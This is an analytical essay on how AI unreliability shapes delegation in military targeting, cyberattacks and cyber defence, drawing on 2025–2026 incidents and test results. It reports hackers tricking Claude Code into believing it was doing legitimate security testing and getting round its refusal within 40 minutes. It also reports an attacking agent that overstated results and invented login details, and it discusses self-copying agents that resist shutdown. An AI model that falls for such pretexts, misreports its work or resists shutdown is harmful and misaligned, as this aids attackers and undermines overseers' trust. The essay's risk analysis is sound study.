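The argument from self-interest is strongest for failures that hurt the people using the weapon. If a drone misses a tank, the drone's crew usually finds out at once and may come under fire. If it hits a family's car that looked like a military vehicle, the crew may record a success. The Patriot shootdowns are consistent with this, since the military restricted the system only after it had killed friendly airmen. A self-interested force will therefore demand weapons that hit their targets and spare its own troops. It has much less reason to demand that they spare civilians, unless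 it faces consequences from the law, allies or the press for killing them.

The Pentagon's latest budget request also lends some support to Gallego's concern. The directive relies on an independent office for operational testing to judge whether autonomous weapons meet its standards, and Liang reports that the request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Even if the new directive keeps every testing requirement, the office would have much less money to check that weapons meet them.

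In June the Senate's armed services committee approved a bill that would make the existing review a legal requirement. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, similar to the reporting in high-reliability organisations. Liang notes that the bill otherwise favours autonomous weapons and may not pass. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

### How closely do projects follow the guidelines?

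In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the Pentagon applies its principles for "responsible AI". These principles date from a 2021 memo, are separate from Directive 3000.09, and cover oversight, testing and monitoring for AI projects in general. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Those the auditors examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

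NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials about ten projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI principles. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations.

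Ten projects are a small sample. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three in ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. Some projects were also so early that their teams may reasonably not have planned monitoring yet. Still, test results go out of date as the enemy changes tactics, and a force that doesn't monitor a system has no good way to notice when the system falls below the standard that justified fielding it.

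The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October. Hegseth argued in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO writes that under the Pentagon's January strategy, "responsible AI" now includes using models without restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. That would rule out exceptions set by a supplier, such as Anthropic's.

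### Targeting in the Iran war

The Pentagon may also be giving AI a larger role in choosing targets. Antipov, relaying a Bloomberg report on internal documents, wrote in June that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine and expected AI to become more important in targeting. This second-hand account leaves unclear how much the software may decide by itself.

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's statement, and the war gives better evidence of what armed forces do in practice. NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab by mistake.

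According to NOTUS, the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. The strike also drew scrutiny to the use of models such as Claude and ChatGPT to identify likely targets, but that doesn't show that either model helped choose the school.

Old data and reliance on AI could both have contributed. If a file listed the school as a military site, software that read the file perfectly would have repeated the error, and so would a person who checked the software's answer against the same file. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had a similar problem, because it had no independent information. More reliable AI would not have helped in either case, but a recent photograph of the school might have.

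The pace of the strikes also left little time to check targets. A thousand attacks in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If each target independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, there is a 63% chance that a list of a thousand includes at least one wrong target. If a proper check takes an analyst four hours, checking every target within a day would take 500 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

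However, the attacker had chosen this pace. A Patriot crew has a minute to decide because the missile is already on its way, but analysts can check fixed targets such as buildings weeks before a war. If AI did contribute to the Minab strike, it may have done so by making it easy to produce more targets than anyone was prepared to check.

According to the Pentagon, a person still made each critical decision. On that account, the military had delegated finding and ranking targets but not the decision to fire, which fits the claim that unreliability limits delegation, at least formally. Whether the limit had any effect in practice depends on what information those people could see and how long they had to decide, and the Pentagon hasn't published either.

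### Why forces delegate before reliability is shown

An armed force compares an unreliable weapon with the alternatives, which may be even worse. For example, pilots in Ukraine fly small attack drones by radio, and the enemy tries to jam the signal, often as the drone nears its target. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, most drones crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the radio link.

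Terminal guidance is a partial solution to jamming. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen, then software tracks the target and steers the last stretch without a signal. Suppose a pilot hits 80% of targets while the link holds, but jamming cuts the link in 70% of attacks, so only 24% of attacks succeed. Software that hits half the time would roughly double the number of hits, although almost no office would accept a 50% failure rate. If a drone costs $500, each hit would cost $1,000 instead of about $2,100.

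The reliability threshold was based on the assumption that an operator could always review the software's work. Jamming makes review impossible in the final seconds of an attack, so the crew must either delegate to the software or miss. But hit counts don't show when the software chose the wrong target. If it locks onto the wrong vehicle in one attack in fifty, a unit that tracks only hits and spending will see no reason to stop using it.

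Terminal guidance also delegates little, because the pilot has already chosen the target. The American directive would therefore treat the drone as semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review. A drone that loses its link before the pilot has chosen a target has to find one alone, which is far riskier. CSIS names Russia's V2U as the closest anyone has come to a drone that can do this. It calls the V2U fully autonomous but also writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, so it is unclear how much the drone decides for itself.

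The number of drones adds to the pressure to automate. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, yet flying one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Automation would let the same people fly many more drones and keep them away from the front, where losing a person is far more serious than losing a machine. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft.

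Cheap drones make failure more tolerable, because a drone that crashes in a field costs its owner little. They also make reliability easier to measure. A force that launches thousands of similar drones a week can soon learn how often they hit, which no one could learn from a handful of expensive missiles. But it gets this evidence by using the drones before it knows how reliable they are. The evidence is also one-sided, because crews know how many drones they launched and often film the hits, but may never learn who was in a vehicle they hit.

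A drone's low cost doesn't reduce the harm when it kills the wrong person. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks that autonomous weapons may work in open sea or sky, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close ground combat, where a child by the road might be playing or planting a bomb. In 2009 Ramos authorised fire on what seemed to be the enemy, based on reports from snipers and machine gunners and on radio intercepts, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos uses this to argue for human judgment, though it also shows human judgment failing with good information, and accepts that software which flagged contradictions might have helped that day. A fair comparison would need the error rates of both soldiers and machines in such conditions, and neither is known precisely.

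Fear of rivals is another reason armed forces may not wait for reliability. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States can't match this by deliberating. If CSIS is right, the disadvantage of waiting grows each month, and a force might sensibly accept a less reliable weapon to learn sooner. But a rival's decision to field a weapon doesn't show that the weapon works, and two countries could each lower their standards because they overestimate the other. CSIS itself recommends experimenting in training exercises, where a failure does less harm and someone records it.

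### Weapons that steer themselves and agents that plan

Terminal guidance in Ukraine's drones does one short task, which a tester can repeat thousands of times against different vehicles, in different weather and with different kinds of jamming, so its use doesn't show that armies are ready to hand battles to general-purpose agents. A language model that helps to plan strikes reads files, combines reports and suggests targets, and every case is different. It may repeat an outdated label or leave out a doubt without any visible failure. Amodei also relied on this distinction when he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital but judged frontier models too unreliable for full autonomy.

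American rules are stricter for narrow autonomous weapons than for more general software that helps people choose targets. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons and explicitly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets may need approval from senior officials. The directive's tests for autonomous weapons probably don't apply to software that proposes a thousand targets for a person to approve one by one, even though a mistake in that software could affect far more strikes.

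CSIS wants the Pentagon to close this gap by redefining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. It expects the change to cover every military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. But the definition still depends on whether a person has to intervene, so a program that only recommends targets would arguably remain outside it, even if the person approving each target had only 86 seconds to do so.

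## How far does unreliability hold attackers back?

Hackers have delegated work to AI agents much as the Pentagon says it does to its targeting software, with people approving what the software proposes. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a hacking group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had persuaded the model that it was testing defences for legitimate security firms. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data.

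People kept a few decisions for themselves: when to move from studying a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen login details to reach further systems, and which data to take in the end. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent worked for one to four hours and the person supervising it for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours on a database and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

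The hackers' agent often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check whatever it claimed, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They still broke into a handful of the targets.

Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the campaign was, and the 80% to 90% figure is best treated as a rough guess. Anthropic based it on the timing and volume of requests, and published no technical evidence that others could check. At its peak the agent made several requests a second, too many for anyone to approve each one. But ordinary scanning software also works faster than any person, so speed doesn't show how much judgement the agent exercised. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. If the hackers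 spent days planning, or checking results with other tools, that work would be missing from the human share.

### Why attackers can afford to fail

If a "handful" means three to six, the hackers succeeded against 10% to 20% of their targets. The web shop would stop using an agent that succeeded that rarely, but a spy agency might be very happy with it.

An attacker whose break-in fails often loses only some computing time, because there are other victims to try, whereas a bad repair can destroy something the shop owns. Suppose each failed try costs a criminal group $20, and having a skilled member check the agent's plan beforehand costs $50. The check can save at most $20 by stopping a try that would have failed, so it is never worth making, however often the agent fails. At a 5% success rate, the group needs 20 tries on average for each success, or about $400 of computing, which many ransoms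 would cover.

If each try succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that *k* tries succeed at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

At a success rate of 5% per try, an attacker has a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries, a 92% chance in 50 and a 99% chance in 90. Repetition hurts the web shop, however, because an agent that fails at 5% of repairs has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50.

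Fraudsters were making up for low success rates with volume long before they had agents. If one person in 1,000 clicks on a fraudulent email, about 3,000 emails give a 95% chance of at least one click. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from spring 2026, cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click when AI has written the email. That would cut the number needed to about 660, but the reduction makes little difference to a fraudster who can send millions of emails.

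The formula overstates the chances of an attacker who wants one particular victim. Suppose one network in ten has a weakness that the agent can exploit half the time, and the agent can't get into the other nine. The average success rate is again 5%. An attacker who tries 50 different networks once each still has a 92% chance of getting into at least one, but an attacker who makes all 50 tries on the same network has only about a 10% chance, because repeated tries help only if that network has the weakness.

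Average test scores don't show whether an agent fails at random or always fails at the same tasks. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. With five tries at each hard challenge, the model would solve about 92% of them if it failed at random, but still only 39% if it always failed at the same ones. It solved none of the most difficult class, and we can't tell from that score whether more tries would have helped.

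An attacker also has to tell whether an agent has succeeded. Many steps in an attack are easy to check. If an agent invents a password, the attacker loses only a moment finding out that it doesn't work, whereas a false report of success in the web shop may go unnoticed until a customer complains. It is harder to judge whether a stolen document is valuable, and an agent that presents public information as secret can waste a lot of an analyst's time.

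### When a failed try gives the attacker away

Trying an invented password may also set off an alarm. Let *e* be the chance that a failed try ends the whole operation, for instance because the target notices and shuts the attacker out. The attacker keeps going until either a success or exposure. A try succeeds with probability *q*, fails and exposes the attacker with probability (1 − *q*)*e*, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance that the operation ends in success is therefore

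*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*e*)

| Success rate per try | 1% exposure | 20% exposure | 50% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 21% | 10% |
| 20% | 96% | 56% | 33% |
| 50% | 99% | 83% | 67% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 95% | 89% |

With an unreliable agent, an attacker's success depends mostly on how often a failure ends the operation. If the agent succeeds on 5% of tries and the attacker keeps trying, the operation succeeds 84% of the time when one failure in a hundred ends it, so an attacker who can fail safely can use a bad agent. When one failure in five ends it, the operation succeeds 21% of the time, and the agent would need to succeed on about 51% of tries to reach 84%. Attackers facing that risk have to wait for a better agent or keep people in control.

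The formula leaves out what happens after a break-in. A thief can take the money and leave, but a spy may want to read a ministry's email for months. Risk compounds over those months as it does over the steps of a long task, so an agent with a 2% chance of giving itself away each day has about a 16% chance of lasting 90 days. In the 2025 campaign, the hackers seem to have handed their continuing access to other teams after the first intrusions. Anthropic doesn't report whether those teams also used agents.

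The company that supplies the agent can also expose an attacker. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign because the attack was so sustained, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified and warned victims. Repeated attempts make up for unreliability, but on a commercial model each one gives the supplier more to see. An attacker can avoid this by running an open model, which anyone can download, on computers the supplier doesn't control.

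### Which attackers does unreliability hold back?

Unreliability holds criminals back least when they will take any victim. They have an almost endless supply of targets, so if one company blocks them, they move on to the next. Those who live in a country that won't extradite them may not mind being identified.

Spies usually want particular secrets from particular organisations, so they can't easily switch targets. A clumsy failure can prompt a search of the whole network and lose them access that took months to gain. States planning sabotage have still more to lose. An agent that disables a hospital instead of a military computer could provoke retaliation, and one that spreads beyond its target could damage the state's allies or the state itself. These losses are so large that a prudent government would keep reviewing even a very reliable agent's destructive actions.

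The 2025 campaign fits this ranking only in part. Its hackers were spies, yet they delegated most of the work. They required their own approval only for the steps most likely to expose them or commit them further, much as the web shop might review only its irreversible commands. Using a stolen password inside a network, for example, is riskier and less common than looking at the network from outside.

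Secrecy can also be a reason to delegate more. Whenever a person rents a server, opens an account or logs in to give an order, they may leave a trace for investigators. A government that cares mainly about not being identified might prefer an agent that does all of this itself, even if it causes more technical failures. AI may also make detection less risky for the attacker. CSIS points out that AI-written code and messages don't show the personal habits that investigators use to identify hackers. If a target can detect an attack but can't tell who was behind it, the attacker has less reason to fear retaliation.

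Attackers also have different agents. States can afford the best models and the engineers to adapt them, so they will probably have highly autonomous agents before most criminals do, even though criminals could make do with worse ones. In the table, a spy with a 50% success rate and 20% exposure does almost exactly as well as a criminal with a 5% success rate and 1% exposure.

States don't always fear uncontrolled spread as much as they should. In 2017 NotPetya, malware that Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, spread far beyond Ukraine and crippled companies around the world. Its makers either misjudged how far it would go or didn't care. In 1988 the Morris worm, a much simpler self-copying program, infected around a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day. An agent that can copy itself, find new computers to run on and resist being shut down would be harder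 to bring back under control than either. But an operator who underestimates the possible loss won't be deterred by it and will delegate too early, as Alexey Grigorev did with a database.

How far unreliability holds attackers back depends on their skill as well as their tolerance for failure. CSIS reports that less skilled criminals often can't recognise mistakes in AI output. Two families of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shared encryption flaws from the same AI-generated template. An amateur may accept failing 19 times in 20, but not having the same hidden flaw spoil every attempt. CrowdStrike, a security company cited by CSIS, expects groups with moderate resources to gain most. They know enough to check and fix an agent's work, but previously lacked the people to attack at the speed and scale that agents allow. So unreliability holds indiscriminate criminals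 back less than other attackers only if they can tell when their agent has failed.

### How attacks changed during 2026

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of scientists, found at the start of 2026 that end-to-end attacks still needed people. In the spring, CSIS similarly called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". It accepted that the Chinese campaign was significant but thought a breach of nine Mexican government agencies was more typical. In that breach, one capable person directed every stage, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to work across hundreds of servers. Claude Code initially refused to help, but within 40 minutes the hacker had got round the refusal and begun live operations.

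CSIS also quotes CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by groups using AI rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. That figure covers all of those groups' attacks, including ones where AI may only have edited an email, and most of the attacks used familiar methods.

Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, writes that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. But by 22 September, when Martin was writing, nobody had seen attacks increase at anything like the record rate at which software makers were fixing weaknesses.

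In early November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not, at the time, seen exploitation rise in line with the number of weaknesses found.

Two accounts later that month described attackers already using agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, reports that attackers are increasingly moving from questioning chatbots to deploying groups of autonomous agents. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use software originally made for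 testing defences and run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

The NCSC's two statements from November can both be true. The first compared exploitation with an enormous surge in known weaknesses. The second was about attacks that use agents, which could rise steeply from a low base and still be a small part of the total. The agency gave no figures, so it isn't clear how many of these attacks are additional and how many come from criminals who would otherwise have attacked with older tools.

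The NCSC's observations are close to what the repeated-attempt formula would predict. The agents exploit no new kinds of weakness and give a typical attacker no new abilities, but they search exhaustively, learn quickly from failures and cost little to run. They are also noisy and easy to detect. Attackers who can move to another victim have little reason to make their agents stealthy, though the NCSC warns that stealth may be a higher priority in future tools. Investigators are also most likely to find noisy attacks, so the agency's account could be missing quieter agents.

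Some evidence also counts against the ranking. The FBI warned that state-sponsored groups as well as criminals were using one of these noisy tools, which was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The state-sponsored groups may care less about secrecy than spies are usually assumed to, or they may use cheap agents for first attempts and keep their better methods for more important targets. Using a tool that many criminals share also makes an attack somewhat harder to trace to a state.

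NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. That seems right for the attacks seen so far, but an increase in scale alone can matter a great deal, because a company that would probably survive ten attempts a year may well not survive 1,000.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

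While these reports of real attacks were coming in, agents were becoming far more reliable in tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how fast models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks is growing. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend.

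The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete it. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

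The institute then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though more time or different instructions might have helped. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

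The newer model was also cheaper. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, 50 tries would cost about $8,400, which even small criminal groups could afford.

Greater reliability helps cautious attackers most. An agent that succeeds three times in ten is already good enough for someone who can fail safely, since at least one of five independent tries would succeed 83% of the time. If half of all failures exposed the attacker, the same agent would succeed before being exposed in only 46% of operations. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even that rate would raise the share of successful operations to 88%. If the December results carried over to real networks,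 unreliability would no longer hold spies back much.

These results may not carry over to networks with active defenders. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team to investigate alarms and remove an intruder, so the test doesn't show whether the models could stay hidden. The exposure formula also counts a whole run as one try, though a successful run can contain many small failures. Suppose a 15-hour run includes 200 failed or odd-looking actions, and a security team has a 1% chance of catching the attacker at each. The agent would get through unnoticed only 13% of the time, even if it always succeeded on an unwatched network. Forming and testing hypotheses is a good way to find a route in, but it may also make the attacker easier to detect.

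A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The results therefore measure movement through a network more than entry into it. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. The mistake may matter less than it seems to, because entry is often easy. CSIS cites a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that weaknesses in how organisations manage identities and logins played a material role in almost 90% of the company's investigations.

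Other differences could make real networks harder or easier to attack. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. They also lacked the internet access that real attackers would have. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That fairly describes their technical ability, but an attack on a monitored network could still succeed less often than one in the range.

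Finally, the institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for the test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. Criminals who can't get round these safeguards will have to use weaker models, at least for a while. In AISI's tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in 2025, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. The institute warns that this gap can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps. If they matched them in about six months, then by the middle of 2027 attackers could run an agent of this strength without a supplier watching.

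### Attacks that allow only one try

Attackers can make up for an unreliable agent only if they can try again. An attack that needs scarce materials and people at the scene may allow one attempt, and after a failure those people may be dead or in prison. With a single attempt, the chance of success is *q*, so an agent that succeeds 5% of the time gives the attacker a 5% chance, however little the planning cost. The attacker therefore has a strong reason to have a person check the plan. Rehearsing on a computer helps only as far as the simulation matches the real world.

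Physical attacks can be cheap to repeat too. A unit in Ukraine with a large supply of $500 drones can afford to lose most of them. Some cyberattacks, by contrast, allow only one try. If a state has a single secret way into a rival's power grid, a mistake may reveal it to the rival, who can then close it for good.

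## How far does unreliability hold defenders back?

When a hacker's agent crashes a server by mistake, the victim usually pays for it. A defender's agent works on computers that its own operator needs, so the operator pays for its mistakes whether or not anyone is attacking. How much this limits delegation depends on what the agent may do. From least to most disruptive, a company could let an agent:

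1. sort alerts, so that analysts see the most suspicious ones first
2. investigate an alert, by gathering logs and working out what probably happened
3. isolate a machine, by cutting it off from the network
4. block an account, which locks a person or program out of everything the account can reach
5. change live software, for example by installing a fix for a security flaw

A mistake in sorting alerts may waste a few minutes or leave a real attack waiting in the queue, while a bad change to live software can stop the whole business.

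### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

Suppose a company's systems log a million events a day, such as logins and opened files, and ten of them are attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events. Each day it raises about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. The Patriot missile defense system had the same problem in Iraq, where friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles.

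The detector is still very useful for sorting, because it leaves analysts about 1,010 events to look at instead of a million. It misses an attack about once every ten days, but people trying to read a million events would surely miss more. If the company instead let the detector isolate a machine at every alarm, false alarms could cut off up to 1,000 of its 5,000 computers a day.

Let *r* be the share of alarms that are real, *B* the loss that the company avoids by acting on a real attack, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting automatically is worthwhile when *rB* is greater than (1 − *r*)*C*, which means that

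*r* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If acting on a real attack saves $50,000, some plausible costs give these minimums:

| Automatic action | Cost of a false alarm | Share of alarms that must be real |
|---|---|---|
| Move an alert up the queue | $1 | 0.002% |
| Investigate | $5 | 0.01% |
| Isolate a laptop | $1,000 | 2% |
| Block an account | $2,500 | 5% |
| Change live software | $50,000 | 50% |

Since 1% of the detector's alarms are real, it can sort alerts and start investigations, but it shouldn't shut anything off. If an agent investigates every alarm, dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 50 false alarms and nine real ones remain, so 16% are real. According to the table, the company could then isolate laptops and block accounts automatically, but not change live software. This assumes that the events that fool the detector don't also fool the agent.

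In practice, attacks are much rarer than ten in a million. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, puts the share of events that turn out to be critical at close to one in ten billion. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events would raise ten million false alarms for every real one. Sophos therefore runs events through several layers of simpler detectors and filters first, and uses language models only afterwards, to gather evidence and coordinate limited responses. Over two weeks, the early layers reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, or fewer than four a day for each organisation. These totals don't show how many attacks the filters discarded.

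Longer investigation doesn't always help. Sophos cites research in which models that reasoned for too long began to change right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. At about 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), harmful changes outnumbered corrections three to one.

Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues told American standards officials in March that agents working alone on critical infrastructure will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and that no agent was close to this (Princeton University, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). Even this may not be reliable enough for spotting rare attacks. The detector in the example already correctly clears 99.9% of harmless events. At 99.999%, it would still raise ten false alarms a day, about as many as true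 alarms.

### What fast, wrong action costs

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes its release as "part of regular operations". Windows computers that received it crashed and kept restarting. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals, airlines and elsewhere.

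CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new kind of detection rule that had 21 fields, while the code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because every earlier rule accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never had to read it. When one of the July rules specified a value there, Falcon looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its data and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

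The company had tested this kind of rule, and several earlier updates had worked. But those updates were poor evidence that the new one was safe, because none of them had used the faulty part of the program. The company's automatic checker also approved the new rules, because it too assumed that there would be 21 values. The update contained settings but no new code, so an operator that reviews an agent's code but lets it change settings freely could make a similar mistake.

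CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once. If it had first gone to 1% of the machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases such updates in stages, watching each group of machines before moving to the next, and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also checks the number of fields and tests each one with specific values. Ten days after the crash, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

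No AI agent caused this accident, but one allowed to update security software on every machine could also crash them all, and could do so more often.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several large organisations had outages within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report these explanations:

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
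|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools failed worldwide | A failure during a server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments ran late | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
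| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services failed | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information went down | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

The clearest public link to AI concerns the NSA. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and officials had urged everyone to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems at the NSA did "not come back up" after this patching. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that he also blamed the PHP fixes for other outages. According to *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026), officials also told a House committee that the disruptions came from routine maintenance and patching.

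The Washington Sun went further, reporting that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused that week's outages. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) notes that the story relied on three sources. One congressional official told the Sun that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than "the system was designed for" (Tangermann, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, 2026).

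That explanation doesn't cover every case. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", and it began deploying the faulty fix months before the October alert about PHP. It has not explained what the fix was for. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, blamed new technology running on very old computers. Officials found no sign that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them.

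None of these accounts attributes the outages to an agent writing or installing a bad patch. The outages are therefore evidence of the harm hurried changes can do, and AI may have contributed to the hurry by finding so many flaws. If defenders also let agents install the fixes, they could make changes faster than they can check them. Clayton expects more outages as organisations modernise old systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026).

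### Can agents write the fixes?

In tests, agents can repair many software flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems searched open-source software for flaws and patched them without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and patched 11 of them.

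These totals combine all seven teams, so they overstate what any one system could do. They also leave out how many bad patches the systems submitted, which matters more to an operator that wants to install patches without review. If an agent fails to produce a patch, the company is no worse off, but a bad patch can take down a working service. And a patch that passes a contest's tests can still fail in use, as CrowdStrike's update did.

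Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues in November that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. This may be partly because an attacker needs only one way to exploit a flaw, while a good fix has to block every way and leave everything else working.

There is even less independent evidence on automatic responses such as isolating machines. Most public figures come from companies that sell these services, and the figures cover how many alerts were handled, not how many machines were isolated by mistake. Sophos, for example, cites the security company Kaspersky, which handled about 400,000 alerts in 2025. AI filtered out false positives before analysts saw them, and 39,000 alerts were investigated further. This supports letting AI sort alerts, but a company deciding whether to let an agent block accounts would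 need to know how often it blocks the wrong ones.

### Proofs that don't depend on the agent

An operator can sometimes use an agent's work without trusting the agent. For example, an agent can write a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as never reading past the end of its data, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies every step. The checker is small and has been verified. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

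This gives the defender the same advantage that attackers get from being able to retry with little loss. A failed proof attempt uses only computing time and does no damage, so the agent's reliability affects how much computing a proof takes, not whether the operator can rely on the proof.

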